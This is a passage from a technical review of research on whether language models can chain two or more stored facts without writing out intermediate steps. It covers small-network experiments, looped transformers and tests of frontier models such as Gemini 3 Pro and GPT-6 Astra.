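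This guess would also explain the half-invented chains if ordinary training had already given Scala one representation that works in both roles. There is some evidence for this from small networks. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained networks on invented facts and found that the networks couldn't use the result of the first fact to look up the second. When the researchers added training examples that map each bridge entity to itself, like "Hay, Hay", the networks answered nearly all the two-hop questions in the simplest data set, though accuracy fell steadily as the number of relations per person rose to nine. Lin and colleagues argue that large models already get the same training from ordinary text, which often requires them to copy or restate a name.

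Their analysis is also a reason to be cautious about the successes. The extra examples worked by linking the first entity directly to the final answer, not by making the network take two steps. This link forms even though the entity and the answer never appear together in training, so, unlike the shortcuts that SOCRATES excludes, it wouldn't be found by searching the training documents.

### A hundred thousand invented biographies

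Facts added by fine-tuning may differ from those a model learns in its original training. Karmim and colleagues avoided this problem by training GPT-2 models from scratch on their invented biographies.

Only half of the people appeared in composed statements, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." All their friends and enemies came from the same half, so nobody in the other half appeared in such a statement, even as someone's friend.

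When the original training included no composed statements, the models answered 97–100% of single-fact questions but only 1% of two-hop questions. Fine-tuning on two-hop questions about the first group raised that group's score to only 8% when the researchers adjusted a small set of added parameters. Adjusting the whole network raised it to 99%, but the model lost almost all its facts about the second group. It had apparently memorised the new answers at the expense of old ones.

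Including composed statements in the original training worked much better, producing the 76% mentioned earlier for the people those statements covered. Karmim and colleagues conclude that composition requires such exposure, but the 76% may not reflect composition. A model that had read where Marcus Halloway's friend was born could recall that sentence without identifying the friend.

Other results in the paper make this more likely. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1–2% in every version of the experiment, so whatever the models had learned didn't carry over to a chain one step longer. In the version that reached 76%, the models could name a person's friend or enemy only 60% of the time, so at least some of the right answers must have skipped the bridge person. The models also did worse, at 60%, on questions for which they got both sub-questions right, whereas they would do better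 on these if they were combining the two facts. But these detailed figures don't fit the 99% that the paper gives for single facts overall, so differences in scoring may account for some of this.

A stronger test of whether exposure teaches a model to combine facts would be to show the model composed statements about some details of each exposed person's friend, such as birth city, and then ask it about others, such as university.

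Karmim and colleagues also found no improvement between 124 million and 774 million parameters, and saw the same pattern in a network built like Llama 3. All of these models are very small by current standards.

### The second fact decides

Zhang and colleagues found that a network may need practice with only one of the two facts. Their invented world has 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 facts. The network learned every fact singly. It also trained on 273,600 two-hop questions, about a third of all the possible ones, but these used only 95% of the facts. Call those facts practised and the other 5% unpractised. A new two-hop question can then be one of four kinds:

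| First fact | Second fact | Zhang and colleagues' name | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Test-II | About 100% | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | Test-OI | Over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Test-IO | Near 0% | 97% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Test-OO | Near 0% | 84% |

In the Imagine example, suppose the network has learned whom Lennon married, but no two-hop question in its training used that fact as the second step. It will fail every question about the spouse of a song's performer when the performer is Lennon. A song that never appeared in a two-hop training question causes far fewer failures.

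The network first memorised the two-hop training questions, much later solved new ones made from practised facts, and later still solved questions with an unpractised first fact. The researchers replaced the internal state for a bridge entity with the state for the same entity reached through a different fact. Early in training this swap ruined the answer, but later it did no harm, and the change came at about the same time as the gains in accuracy. The network had come to represent Lennon the same way whichever song led to him, so it could combine any first fact with a practised second one.

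That doesn't help when the second fact is unpractised, because the upper layers have learned only to pass that fact on, not to look it up.

Two experiments support this account. In the first, Zhang and colleagues stopped the upper three layers from drawing on earlier words. This barely affected single-fact answers but reduced two-hop accuracy almost to zero. In the second, they trained the upper layers further on the unpractised facts, presented as internal states instead of words. This took less than an hour, after 263 hours of ordinary training, and involved no new two-hop questions. Accuracy on questions with an unpractised second fact rose substantially. The second experiment is more convincing because it supplied only the ability that the upper layers supposedly lacked.

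### Looping the layers

The looped network doesn't need the extra training. It has four layers and runs through them twice, using the output of the first pass as the input to the second. Anything the layers learn about looking up a single fact is therefore also available for the second hop. Back-patching also gives a model a second pass through some of its layers, but only after training, and the layers are chosen separately for each question. A looped network is trained with both passes, so its internal states have to take a form that the same layers can process again.

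Measurements of the states are consistent with this. Halfway through the ordinary network, the state for a bridge entity had a similarity of 0.00 to the state the first layer produces from that entity's name, where 1 means identical. In the looped network, the similarity was 0.81.

The remedy also worked on real facts, though less well. With facts from Wikidata, a looped GPT-style network answered 79% of questions with an unpractised second fact and 66% of those with two unpractised facts. A Llama-style network reached 74% and 62%. On the invented facts, the Llama-style network reached 54% when both were unpractised. The results also depend on depth, as a looped network with only four layers in total reached about 10% on this hardest kind of question. For the paper's main network, the table gives 97% with an unpractised first fact and 84% with two, but an appendix gives 80% and 60%.

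Looping changes where a network can use its facts, but a looped network still needs many two-hop questions in training. Zhang and colleagues supplied 7.2 for every practised fact. They cite an earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that networks generalise to new combinations only above a ratio of about 5.4. The facts behind 2WikiMultiHopQA, an ordinary multi-hop dataset, give a ratio of only about 0.5. To get enough real two-hop questions, Zhang's team had to pick a dense cluster of facts around 100 unusually well-connected people.

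They trained every looped network from scratch, so the results don't show whether looping could repair an existing language model. Training on written steps also still works better than looping. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which it brought accuracy close to 100%, even when both facts were unpractised. Unlike looping, that training requires examples that state the bridge entity.

### Fitting the three experiments together

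The idea of practised and unpractised facts makes sense of most of the results:

| Experiment | First fact practised? | Second fact practised? | Accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni and colleagues, both facts invented | No | No | Chance |
| Balesni and colleagues, second fact real | No | Possibly | About 20% |
| Karmim and colleagues, people without exposure | No | No | 1–2% |
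| Karmim and colleagues, people with exposure | Yes | Yes | Up to 76% |
| Zhang and colleagues, only second fact practised | No | Yes | Over 80% |
| Zhang and colleagues, only first fact practised | Yes | No | Near 0% |

Zhang and colleagues would predict the two complete failures in the first and third rows, since neither fact had been part of a two-hop example. The half-invented chains also fit their prediction if Llama 3's original training included facts about Scala as second hops, which is plausible, but nobody can check it. These chains contradict the broadest reading of Karmim and colleagues' conclusion, because the model could sometimes combine a fact about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen with another even though she never appeared in a composed statement. This suggests that the person doesn't need to have appeared in such a statement, although the second fact may still need to have.

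The demonstrated chains about Russ and the other characters may have been too few to teach a general skill. They provided one two-hop question for every two facts, and Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that this may have put too little pressure on the models to learn composition instead of memorising each answer.

In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston and Belrose (2025) found a stricter requirement. Their networks could combine two invented facts only if the first had already been used as a first hop and the second as a second hop. Zhang and colleagues' network could combine facts even when the first had not been used as a first hop, but only late in a very long training run, so a shorter run might have given the stricter result. The two studies agree more closely on how much capacity two-hop reasoning requires. Johnston and Belrose estimate that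 answering two-hop questions without written steps takes about twice as much of a network's capacity as learning the single facts. We would expect this if the network has to store a fact once in its lower layers and again in its upper ones, whereas a looped network should be able to store it only once.

Full-sized models show a sign of the same asymmetry. Shi used several methods to change facts in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One method, AlphaEdit, writes a new fact into the early layers, where the model processes the subject's name. After these edits, the models could use the new fact as a first hop in about half of the questions (46–53%) but as a second hop in only 2–12%. By the time the model has worked out the bridge entity, it has presumably passed the layers that hold the new fact.

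Plain fine-tuning seems to contradict this, since Shi's models correctly answered 81–89% of the two-hop questions that ended in the new fact. But many of those correct answers may come from a tendency to repeat the new answer. After fine-tuning, the models kept only 26–42% of their earlier right answers about other subjects of the same relation. For example, after learning that one person was now a citizen of Japan, a model might say "Japan" for other people too.

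### Do small or fine-tuned models behave like large pretrained ones?

The most serious objection to the work on fictional couples is that fine-tuning may store facts badly, and Shi's results largely support it. The fine-tuned models stated 97–100% of their new facts correctly. But when the new fact came first in a two-hop question, they answered only 30% correctly, compared with 51–54% on the same chains with their original facts.

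In most cases, the models' internal representation of the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" was still closer to the old country than to the new one. Fine-tuning had trained them to output "Japan" as an answer, but not to represent the phrase as a reference to Japan. In 25–56% of their errors, the models gave the new fact itself, such as "Japan" when the question asked for Japan's head of state.

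Shi then added a training goal that makes the model's internal state for the phrase match its state when it reads the word "Japan" in an ordinary sentence. Accuracy rose to 62–71%, higher than the models' accuracy on their own facts, even though the training included no two-hop questions. On the half-invented chains of Balesni and colleagues, Llama 3 8B went from 17% with plain fine-tuning to 49%. It answered 67% correctly when the question named the real entity, so the change closed almost two-thirds of the gap. Practice questions written for each new fact gave 27–34%, no real improvement on plain fine-tuning.

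This complicates the distinction between knowledge gaps and decomposition failures. A fine-tuned model can answer both sub-questions correctly and still fail the whole question, which is by definition a decomposition failure. Yet storing the same fact differently fixes much of the failure, without any training in how to combine facts. A correct reply to "Which country is she a citizen of?" shows that the model can state the fact, but not that it has the fact in a form it can use. Shi's method requires a bridge entity that the model already knows well, so we can't tell from these results whether the method would help with Russ and Hay.

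Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the networks of Karmim and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues learned their facts in their original training. But those networks are tiny, and their training text contained little besides the invented facts. A larger model trained on ordinary text might learn to combine facts on its own. Size alone doesn't seem to be enough at the scales tested. GPT-4o, a much larger model, failed on the fictional couples just as Llama 3 8B did. In Shi's tests, plain fine-tuning improved only from 30% to 38% when the model doubled in size to 14 billion parameters.

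*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) tests this with ordinary text on a large scale. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of web text. Each 8-billion-parameter run cost about $100,000. In one test, the prompt gives the birth years of three people. Three more sentences each say that a new person was born in the same year as one of those three, and the question asks when one of the new people was born. The model must answer immediately. The prompt contains all the facts in seven short sentences, so neither recall nor storage should be a problem.

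Guessing among the three years is correct 33.3% of the time. Nearly every model stayed within five percentage points of that, although all scored at least 99% when the prompt stated the year directly. Only the 8-billion-parameter standard transformers did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the sentences. Changing the wording or the kind of fact made no difference.

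Ordinary training can therefore produce a model with good general knowledge and almost no ability to combine two facts in a single step. This result isn't quite comparable with those for planted facts, because a model might combine stored facts differently from facts in a prompt. Llama 3 8B did succeed when Balesni and colleagues put the facts in the prompt, but it had trained on about 15 times as much text and had also been trained to follow instructions. Frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra have had far more training still, and Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may well learn the skill.

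Targeted practice may matter more than size. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that large language models also tend to guess when a prompt contains distracting statements. But a network with only three layers, trained specifically on such questions, guessed for a long time and then suddenly reached 100% accuracy. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple two-hop examples to the training text well before the one-trillion-token mark, so that a model learns to combine facts while it is still acquiring them. The 64 runs didn't test this advice.

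Practice would be harder to provide for longer chains. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* reports that the training data a network needs grows exponentially with the number of hops, while the number of layers it needs grows only linearly. Ordering the training from easier to harder material reduced the data needed but didn't remove the problem. The 40,000 facts in Zhang and colleagues' invented world form about 800,000 two-hop chains and 16 million three-hop chains, so practising a third of the three-hop chains would take over five million questions. When a model can write down its steps or answer one sub-question at a time, each extra hop requires only one more single-fact answer.

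## Answering without written steps: frontier models in 2026

Most measurements of latent answering come from small networks or from language models no newer than early 2025. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested newer models on facts they had learned in ordinary training. Without written steps, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 got 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

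### Questions that run through numbers

One of Greenblatt's examples asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The other questions work in much the same way:

1. Start with a fact that is a whole number, such as an atomic number, a person's age at death or a US state's seats in the House of Representatives.
2. Use the number to pick an element, the state that was that number to join the union, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus the number.
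3. To add a hop, ask for something about the state or the winner, such as the state's motto or the day of the month on which the winner was born.
4. If that answer is a number too, use it to pick another element, state or winner.

Shortcuts are unlikely because few documents would connect Tesla with radon. Greenblatt also chose the templates so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time, for both final and intermediate answers. He avoided phrases like "the 17th US president" because a model can read that almost as another name for Andrew Johnson, in which case the first hop would hardly count.

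Bad planning is also an unlikely cause of failure, because brackets around the inner question show where the first hop ends. Missing knowledge is a minor cause, at least for Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly and 96.8% of the full multi-hop questions when it could reason first. Nearly all its failures without reasoning must therefore be failures of composition. Greenblatt reports this check only for Opus 4.5. If Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge of the facts is equally good, its compositionality gap is about 40% at two hops and 66% at three.

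Even so, this is a big improvement. On the SOCRATES questions, the best models reached only 5–6% when the bridge was a year, and Greenblatt's bridges are also mostly numbers. The comparison is rough because the questions and prompts differ.

If Gemini's links were equally reliable and independent, it would score 36% (0.6²) at three hops and 22% (0.6³) at four. Its actual three-hop score fits, but its four-hop score is far lower. The model may run out of layers. The four-hop questions may also rely on harder facts. All the examples Greenblatt lists pass through a celebrity's day of birth or a state's number of counties, which are awkward to recall in the middle of a chain.

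### Filler tokens and repeated questions

The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 include some help from filler tokens, which are extra text with no information about the answer. Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question.

| | 2 hops, no filler | 2 hops, filler | 3 hops, no filler | 3 hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

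Filler can help because a model runs its layers at every token and can use the results when it answers. In a standard transformer, this adds parallel computation but no extra layers in sequence. A result from layer 20 at one token is available to later tokens only from layer 21 on, whereas a written step enters again at the first layer. So filler can't directly help when the model identifies the bridge entity in too late a layer to look up the second fact. It might help the model find the bridge in an earlier layer, or look up the second fact for several possible bridges at once.

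Counting is an odd filler for these questions, though, because a list from 1 to 300 puts the bridge entity, 86, in the text among 299 other numbers. The model could recall "radon" when it reaches 86 and select it once it has worked out Tesla's age. Dots or random words would be a cleaner test.

This can't be the whole explanation, because repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler, and a repeated question doesn't contain the bridge. In the models Greenblatt plotted, accuracy rose smoothly with more filler or more repeats. He left Gemini out of that comparison because it started reasoning much more often under some settings.

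Gemini's scores are less certain because Google offers no way to switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. Greenblatt therefore wrote the beginning of the model's reply for it, gave it 20 worked examples, and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. This unusual set-up may have lowered its score. The score could also be too high, because the service that relayed his requests may sometimes have failed to pass on the model's reasoning. He puts the chance of a serious overestimate at slightly under 10%. Two results support his estimate. Gemini stayed near chance on four-hop questions, which it should have been able to solve with hidden reasoning, and changing the 20-token limit on replies made little difference.

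The choice of facts also affects the scores. When Greenblatt kept only the templates he thought used better-known facts, Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. He suspects that Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners, but has little confidence in that explanation.

### Adding two facts is easier than chaining them

A model might fail these questions because it can't recall two facts at once, whatever their order. Two questions from a January 2023 bet on the forecasting site Manifold offer a way to check. Leo Gao set them to test his prediction that language models would go on struggling to combine facts without written steps. The first asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. The second asks which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number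 of faces on a cube.

Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered the first question correctly in all 128 attempts. Opus 4.5 never answered the second correctly, while Gemini answered it correctly in 80% of attempts with filler and 20% without. Greenblatt then built a larger set of questions of each kind. The table shows results for Opus 4.5 with the question repeated five times and for Gemini with filler.

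| | Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Add two facts, then name the element with that atomic number | 7.3% | 36.0% |

The second task needs only one more fact, and a frontier model can hardly fail to know the name of element 82. The fall from 89% to 36% is therefore very probably due to the order of the steps. The two facts in a sum don't depend on each other, so the model can recall them side by side, but it can't look up the element until it has the total. (The two sets aren't perfectly matched, because the harder one leaves out facts about atomic numbers.)

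Small errors also matter more in a chain than in a sum. When Gemini had to add six facts, 75% of its totals were within 10 of the right answer, even though half of the right answers were 288 or more. But an approximate total is no use for finding an element, since the neighbouring number belongs to a different one.

Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 the facts in the prompt, as tables listing every possible value for each hop. When he repeated the problem and the tables, the model answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones, by matching text rather than recalling facts. Opus 4.5 can evidently follow three links without writing them down, so its failures without the tables must come from recalling facts along the way. This fits the account in which a model can look up a stored fact only in certain layers but can use a fact in the prompt at any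 layer.

### GPT-6 Astra, one hop at a time

In September 2026 Rohan Subramani compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts he had written. Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off, so he told both models not to reason and to give the answer as their first token. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 runs per model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

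The most useful prompts for comparing with a sub-question dialogue form a series of four. The longest version starts from the city where Albert Einstein was born and continues like this:

1. the longest river through that city
2. the national capital farthest downstream on that river
3. the inventor whose name the capital's international airport bears
4. the number of letters in the inventor's surname
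5. the element with that atomic number

Each shorter version replaces the start of the chain with its answer. Subramani left the final answers out of his post so that future models wouldn't train on them.

| The question starts from | Steps left | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
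| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |

This is similar to filling the placeholders in a sub-question dialogue with the correct bridge entities, except that the model must answer all the remaining hops at once instead of one at a time. The series therefore shows how many hops the model can chain together, which a dialogue of single-hop questions can't show.

Subramani's results don't show why the longer chains fail. Naming Ulm shortens the chain by one hop, but it also supplies a fact, and Subramani didn't ask for any of the facts separately. A model this strong surely knows where Einstein was born, so the rise from 20% to 62% almost certainly comes from the shorter chain. The last step is less clear. To get from the Danube to Belgrade, the model has to know which capitals lie on the river and in what order, and it may be unsure of that even when asked directly.

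Three more questions would settle this for Astra: where Einstein was born, which is the longest river through Ulm, and which capital lies farthest down the Danube. Astra's 100% on the Belgrade version already shows that it knows the remaining facts and can combine them. Sol would need a question for every hop, because its 30% on the same version could mean either that it doesn't know whom the airport is named after or that it can't get from the name to the element. A further control that keeps the extra words but removes the hop, such as asking about "Belgrade, the capital farthest down the Danube", would show whether the length of the question matters by itself.

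A model could also guess the right airport without following the river, because few international airports are named after inventors. But guessing would work equally well in all four versions, and Astra's accuracy depends heavily on where the chain starts, so guessing can explain at most some of the 20%.

The middle of the table deserves less weight than its ends. Astra's 62% and 70% are 31 and 35 right answers out of 50, a difference that could easily be chance. Repeated runs also measure only how reliably the model answers one question. Subramani describes the study as unsystematic and suggests that someone else add error bars and more models. Greenblatt's results show that a single question can mislead, since Gemini scored 80% on Gao's harder question but 36% on the set modelled on it.

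Other prompts in the study gave similarly uneven results. In one, the model must name a famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to brew sake. Astra answered correctly every time, but Sol never did. In a longer version, the model must first identify a country from its flag and then work out its national drink, and Astra was still right every time. Neither model ever solved another of the prompts, a short decoding puzzle.

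Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when at least one of the facts is fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. Two-hop questions may therefore no longer produce many decomposition failures in the strongest models, even when those models answer without written steps. This study and the larger one described below date from September 2026, so they don't cover models released since then.

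### Does looping explain the jump?

Subramani suggests that looping, which helped the small networks described earlier, may explain Astra's improvement. A second pass would let the model try again to retrieve facts stored in the early layers, and would carry back much more information than a single written token can.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether Astra has such loops. The Information reported shortly before the release that it does, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed this when Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, reviewed the evidence later that month. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said only that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka points out that this would also be true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers. He considers looping very likely but thinks better training methods and data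 account for most of Astra's performance.

Raschka also describes a 2025 study in which looping hardly changed how much information a model could store but improved its answers to multi-step maths problems. He concludes that looping doesn't help a model retrieve more knowledge. His conclusion doesn't count against Subramani's idea, which concerns facts the model has already stored but can't access at the second or third hop.

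Subramani reports OpenAI's explanation that Astra is simply more intelligent. He objects that this leaves out the mechanism, since something in the model must allow more retrievals within one answer. The objection is fair, but the mechanism could come from either training or looping. The small networks learned to use a fact as a second hop after enough training, with no change to their layers. Astra and Sol also differ in training, so comparing them can't separate its effect from that of looping. Separating the two effects would require two versions of one model, trained on the same data with and without the loop.

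### From hops to minutes

Hops are only one way to measure what a model can do without writing. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, used human working time instead ("no-CoT" means without chain of thought). With a large group of co-authors, including Greenblatt, they tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks that include maths, code and general knowledge. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. They find it by fitting a curve of this form to the results:

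P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)ᵏ)

Here P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the horizon, and k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5.5, H was about three minutes. The horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019, a trend that would bring it to about 25 minutes by 2030.

Astra seems to have reached that point several years early. The UK's AI Security Institute measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra on competition maths, against 3.6 minutes for Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The institute warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. Subramani wrote his own questions partly because of this concern, and the results largely removed his suspicion that contamination explained the jump.

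*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's No-CoT Time Horizon* gives a similar figure on 31 of the short-answer benchmarks, but the figure depends on an assumption about how Astra would do on longer tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which leaves little to fit a curve to. Without the assumption, the fit gives H = 2.5 hours and k = 0.28, a curve so flat that the success rate falls only from 80% on one-minute tasks to 50% on 150-minute tasks. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered H to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. One commenter objected that Astra might well solve some two-hour tasks, and preferred to say only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes, which seems safer.

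Even a horizon of 8 minutes would be well ahead of the old trend, but we can infer little from it about multi-hop questions. Subramani estimates that a person who knows the facts would need less than two minutes for the factual questions that Astra answers correctly only some of the time. Astra's horizon on single benchmarks ranges from 15 seconds, on KenKen number puzzles, to 2.6 hours, on spotting sabotage from another model's actions. Human time is a poor measure of how many dependent steps a task contains, and a long task made of parallel steps may be easier for a model than a short chain of dependent ones.

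One of the saturated benchmarks, n-hop lookup, consists of chains. Astra scored 100% on it, with no errors even at ten hops, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%. Yet Astra answered the six-step question about Einstein's birthplace correctly in only a fifth of its attempts. The name "n-hop lookup" suggests that the task supplies the facts in the prompt, as Greenblatt's tables did for Opus 4.5. If so, both models can follow long chains through facts in the prompt but often fail when they have to recall each fact themselves.
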